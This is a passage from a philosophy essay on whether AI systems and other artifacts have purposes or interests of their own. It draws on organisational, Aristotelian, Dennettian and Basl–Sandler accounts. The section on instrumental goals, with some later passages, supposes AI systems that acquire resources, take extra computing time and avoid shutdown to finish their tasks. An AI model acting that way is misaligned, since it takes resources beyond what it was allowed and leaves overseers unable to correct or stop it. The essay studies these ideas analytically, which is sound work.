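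Mossio and colleagues left artifacts for later work, though they expected their account to apply to artifacts too. The three conditions don't require living cells. Suppose a program earned money, rented its own servers, moved to another when one failed, and wrote and repaired the routines for doing all this. The hardware would be to the program roughly what oxygen is to an animal, and the routines would come close to meeting all three conditions.

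The organisational account also treats exaptation differently from selection-based theories. A trait that begins to help maintain an animal can have a function before selection has acted on the new use, and a trait that no longer does anything for the animal has lost its function. Swampman's heart would probably be for pumping too, because his body keeps the heart alive even though it didn't grow it. On this account, training history alone can't give an AI system intrinsic purposes, but the lack of an evolutionary history doesn't rule them out.

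### Organisms modelled on machines

Twentieth-century scientists often tried to explain purpose in organisms by comparing organisms to machines. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that purposive behaviour depends on *negative feedback*, in which a system corrects its own departures from some state. Their paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* in 1958 for a scientifically respectable kind of purpose, which the biologist Ernst Mayr later attributed to a genetic program. Mayr held that natural selection produces the program and each cell follows its instructions, and in 1974 he declared the problem of purpose solved.

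Nahas argues that a goal has to be somebody's, and that these *artifact models* all make the mistake of describing a mechanism without identifying the agent who has the goal. A toilet cistern, for example, also works by negative feedback, but we would naturally say that the householder wants a full tank and that the cistern has no interest in whether it is full. If feedback alone can't give the cistern a goal of its own, finding feedback in a frog won't show that the frog has one.

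Nahas concludes that the artifact models reverse the order of explanation. An artifact has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal, so we must understand agents before we can understand what artifacts are for. For Nahas, agents are systems that pursue a particular *way of life* through many activities that fit together over a whole life cycle. This is broader than self-maintenance, and Nahas criticises the organisational approach for focusing on the physical basis of purpose and taking too narrow a view of what purposes can explain.

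The criticism of feedback is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out that an artifact could be an agent. Even if the functions of clocks depend on the people who use them, other artifacts might have functions that don't. A machine might have a function for its owner and also pursue a way of life. Nahas acknowledges that the ecological approach to agency, on which this view builds, may not specify clearly enough when a system qualifies as an agent. That matters more for machines than for frogs, because we can recognise that a frog is living some kind of life without a precise test.

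### Purposes set from outside

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak 2025) gives a current version of the objection for AI. Rehak argues that AI systems are complex tools that carry out purposes people have set from outside. He says a chatbot gives different answers to the same question only because its developers deliberately included random choices. Similarly, he says that machines people call autonomous pursue their tasks flexibly, but within goals and rules that someone else determines. He also worries that describing a system as an independent agent draws attention away from the responsibility of the company or authority that deployed it.

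Rehak's demanding definition of agency includes an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He denies that AI systems have internal representations, which is hard to reconcile with Othello-GPT, whose predictions changed when researchers altered its record of the board. His claim about external purposes also fits the CoinRun network badly, because nobody had set it the goal of moving right. Rehak attributes unexpected behaviour to complex randomness or error. The network did fail by its designers' standard, but it was skilled at moving right. Rehak would surely still be correct to deny that it made a conscious decision or was responsible for anything.

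Rehak also argues that these systems are tools because manufacturers adjust them when they fail to fulfil their purposes. This shows that manufacturers control the systems, but it doesn't alone show that the systems have no purposes of their own. Shepherds retrain disobedient dogs, even though dogs have purposes of their own.

A related objection comes from *enactivism*, which bases agency on the biological organisation of living things. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes three conditions that enactivists commonly set. An agent must set its own boundaries, instead of having an observer define them. Its norms must come from the conditions of its own existence, as Mossio and colleagues say a flame's do. It must also actively regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these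 conditions and concluded that current language models are not agents. The second condition seems decisive, because a model that gives a false answer fails by its users' standards but is no less likely to go on existing, unless people decide to withdraw it.

### Ends imposed, means required

In an earlier paper, *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, Fourie drew on Aristotle to argue that the fact that an artifact's purposes are borrowed is itself a reason for caution. An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. AI researchers worry about a few that would help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

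The argument depends on what Aristotle called *hypothetical necessity*, which means that something is necessary if a given end is to come about. Bricks and beams have no tendency to form houses, but whoever wants a house needs materials of that sort. Similarly, if people set an AI system a goal that takes a long time to reach, some things become necessary for reaching it whether or not anyone listed them. A system that must code medical records until morning has to keep running until then, and it may need more than its share of computing time if there isn't enough to go around.

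Artifacts also lack an inner principle that confines them to the functions their makers intended. A horse's form keeps it from becoming a cow, but a bed's form doesn't keep people from using it for something else. An artifact can therefore behave in ways nobody planned while working exactly as its structure determines. Some of this behavior will be accidental, as when the man in Aristotle's example goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. The paper concludes that people should expect instrumental goals in complex AI systems and manage them as features, rather than hope to eliminate them like software bugs.

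It is reasonable to expect such goals, but the argument needs another step. A system may need to stay on to do its task, but that doesn't show it will act to stay on, just as a house needs bricks but does nothing to get them. The system must also be able to detect the need, or training must have favoured behaviour that happens to meet it. Aristotle's principle can't supply this step, but long training on difficult tasks may well do so.

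It is also doubtful that being an artifact makes the difference. Aristotle applied hypothetical necessity to living things too. A squirrel, for example, needs a store of food to survive the winter. An organism's inner principle also does not confine its parts to their old uses, as the heron's wing shows. We should expect unplanned means wherever something capable pursues a distant end, whoever set that end.

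The paper recommends managing these goals instead of eliminating them, but one of its proposals could eliminate some of them. It suggests that developers shorten the period over which a system plans, so that the system has less need of resources or self-preservation. What is necessary for one end may be unnecessary for another, so if this worked, it would eliminate some instrumental goals by removing the reason for them.

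The theories differ on a system that did preserve itself. On the Aristotelian view, it would be preserving itself for an end that people had imposed on it, however well it succeeded. On the organisational account, it would acquire a standard of its own if it came to produce and maintain its own parts, even though it had begun to protect itself only to finish the hospital's records.

### A robot for a frozen owner

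Dennett accepts that the purposes of artifacts are derived, but he thinks people's are too. In the paper that describes the coin-tester in Panama, he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than 400 years, and its occupant can't count on remote descendants to look after it.

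One solution would be a fixed installation in a place with plenty of sunlight and water, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. The alternative is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and get out of danger. Dennett remarks that plants use the first solution and animals the second. Because the owner will be unconscious, the robot has to recognise opportunities and make its own plans as circumstances change. It exists only to protect the owner, and its moves are good or bad depending on whether they help it do that.

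Anyone who thinks that artifacts have only borrowed purposes will say the same of this robot, however intelligent it becomes. Dennett replies that people are in the same position, since they are, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase, survival machines for their genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) writes that the biology behind this suggestion was uncontroversial, so he was at first dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed it as too radical.

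Dennett's claim is mainly about *intentionality*, the capacity of thoughts or signals to be about something, but he thinks what they are about depends on the purposes they serve. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes his comparison between a shopping list on paper and a shopping list in the head. People usually say that the paper list means something only because somebody wrote it to mean that. Dennett holds that the list in the head derives its meaning in the same way, from natural selection. On his view, machines are not a special case, because nothing has underived purposes, except possibly genes.

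Nanay asks whether natural selection can explain people's minds in the way a programmer's design explains what a program does. Programmers plan in advance and natural selection doesn't, but he thinks Dennett can accept this difference. Dennett does need selection to explain why people have minds that are about things. Some philosophers, including Cummins, deny that selection can explain why organisms have the traits they do.

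Suppose an animal has two offspring, a female and a male. A mutation gives the female sharper teeth, and the male, who lacks them, dies young. The female then has a daughter with sharp teeth. Elliott Sober argues that the daughter has sharp teeth because the mutation arose in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death explains nothing about her teeth, since she would have had them even if he had lived.

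Karen Neander grants that a single round of selection can't explain why a particular individual has a trait, but she doesn't grant this for selection that accumulates over many generations. Her view seems right for complicated traits. An eye requires many mutations, each occurring in an animal that already has the earlier ones, and selection makes such animals common. Nanay adds that Dennett needs to explain only why intentionality is present in the human population, so it doesn't matter if selection can't explain why a particular person has it. Nanay still regards the general dispute as a serious problem for Dennett, whose argument takes one side of it for granted.

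Sober's objection doesn't carry over to trained AI systems. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, so it helps explain why that network has the abilities it has. In this respect training is more like programming than natural selection, and there is a stronger case for calling an AI system's purposes derived than for calling a person's derived.

But the dispute about explanation may not be the important one. A purpose can be borrowed in the sense that somebody else has it and wants it served. The robot's purposes are borrowed in this sense because its owner wants to survive, but a person's are not, because genes want nothing and natural selection has no plans that people could be carrying out. In a weaker sense, a purpose is borrowed if something outside the agent explains it, and then both the robot's and the person's are borrowed. Dennett relies on the weaker sense, in which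 the parallel holds, but most people who make the objection have the first in mind.

Neither sense rules out that a purpose also belongs to the thing that pursues it. In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler (2013) imagine parents who use genetics and upbringing to give their child a strong desire to be a musician. The desire is the child's even though the parents' intentions explain it, so explaining where a goal came from does not settle who has it.

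Dennett's robot may have a better claim to intrinsic purposes than his opponents allow. Nobody will service it for four centuries, so it would probably have to repair itself and make its own spare parts. It would then come close to meeting the three conditions of Mossio and colleagues, and parts that helped it maintain itself would have functions within the robot. If its owner died in the capsule in 2150, the robot would have nobody left to serve, but its continuing search for energy could still succeed or fail.

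### A good of its own

If the robot could succeed or fail after its owner's death, it might seem that things could also be good or bad for it. Basl and Sandler say that a thing has *a good of its own* if it can benefit or be harmed in a way that makes sense without mentioning anyone else's good. Sunlight is good for a sugar maple and acid rain is bad for it, even if no one knows the tree exists. A laptop appears different, since dropping it seems bad only for its owner.

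Synthetic organisms, such as bacteria engineered to produce an ingredient of a malaria drug, raise the question because they are both organisms and artifacts. Basl says in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that they force us to reconsider a "central dogma" of environmental ethics, that organisms have interests deserving moral consideration and artifacts do not.

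Peter Singer and others hold that only *sentient* beings, those that can feel, have interests. Basl and Sandler reply by separating taking an interest in something from having an interest in it. A maple can't care about sunlight, but sunlight can be in its interest. Their argument for this has three premises:

1. The parts and processes of a non-sentient organism are there because selection favoured their effects.
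2. If a thing's parts and processes have such a history, the thing is organised towards goals.
3. If a thing is organised towards goals, it has a good of its own, and its goals determine what is good for it.

It follows that maples have a good of their own. But people also select the parts of artifacts for their effects, which is why a wheelbarrow has two handles and a thermos has a lid. The same premises therefore imply that wheelbarrows and thermoses have a good of their own.

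Basl and Sandler examine several differences between organisms and artifacts that might block this result. They say the objection that artifacts aren't alive merely repeats the claim in dispute, unless someone can say why life matters here. Organisms respond to disturbances, but some machines do too. A computer, for example, speeds up its fan when its processor is hot. Human design can't be the obstacle, since an engineered microbe with only the genes it needs to survive would still be worse off without nutrients. It also doesn't matter that people make artifacts for their own use. People bred dogs to herd sheep and blueberry bushes for fruit, but a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as for the shepherd, and alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes.

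They accept the surprising conclusion and try to make it less surprising. They suggest that even if humans died out, soaking in water would still be bad for iron pans, and catching fire would still be bad for computers. They also accept, much as Millikan does about Swampman's heart, that a flower formed by pure chance would have no good of its own, although an identical ordinary flower would.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. The parts of a wheelbarrow have functions, but the wheelbarrow doesn't adjust its behaviour to reach a goal, and it isn't a learner of the kind Butlin requires. Basl and Sandler can reply that by "goals" they mean only ends that selection has given a thing. But then the third premise becomes less obvious, because it implies that exploding is good for a bomb, whose parts are there to make it explode. This sounds absurd, although a defender could point out that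 what selection favours in an organism may also destroy it, as when salmon die after spawning.

The argument treats maples and wheelbarrows alike, so someone who can't believe that wheelbarrows have interests can use it in reverse. If selected functions would give a wheelbarrow interests, and it has none, then selected functions don't give anything interests, and maples need some other basis for theirs. Without one, we return to Singer's view that interests require sentience. Basl and Sandler object that we would then be unable to explain why acid rain is bad for maples. A sceptic could answer that acid rain is bad for maples as water is bad for electronics. It stops them working properly, but that is no reason to credit either with interests.

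Basing interests on self-maintenance would separate the maple from the wheelbarrow, since only the maple maintains itself. But a flame or a hurricane also maintains itself, and some philosophers have argued that such things would then have a good of their own. Also requiring differentiated parts would exclude them, but that requirement needs a justification here, because Mossio and colleagues introduced it to explain why flames have no functions, and a thing without functions might still fare well or badly.

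Basl's view of machines, as he and Sandler present it, is less radical than it first appears, because people may owe a machine's good little or no consideration. Computers and thermostats have a good of their own in the same sense as trees, but Basl and Sandler say that having a good is necessary, not sufficient, for having moral claims on others. On their account, a hospital's coding model would also have a good of its own if training counts as selection, and illegible notes would be bad for it, as alkaline soil is for blueberries. The hospital would need a further reason to consider this when deciding which notes to send. The most familiar reason would be that the model can suffer, but its functions couldn't establish that.
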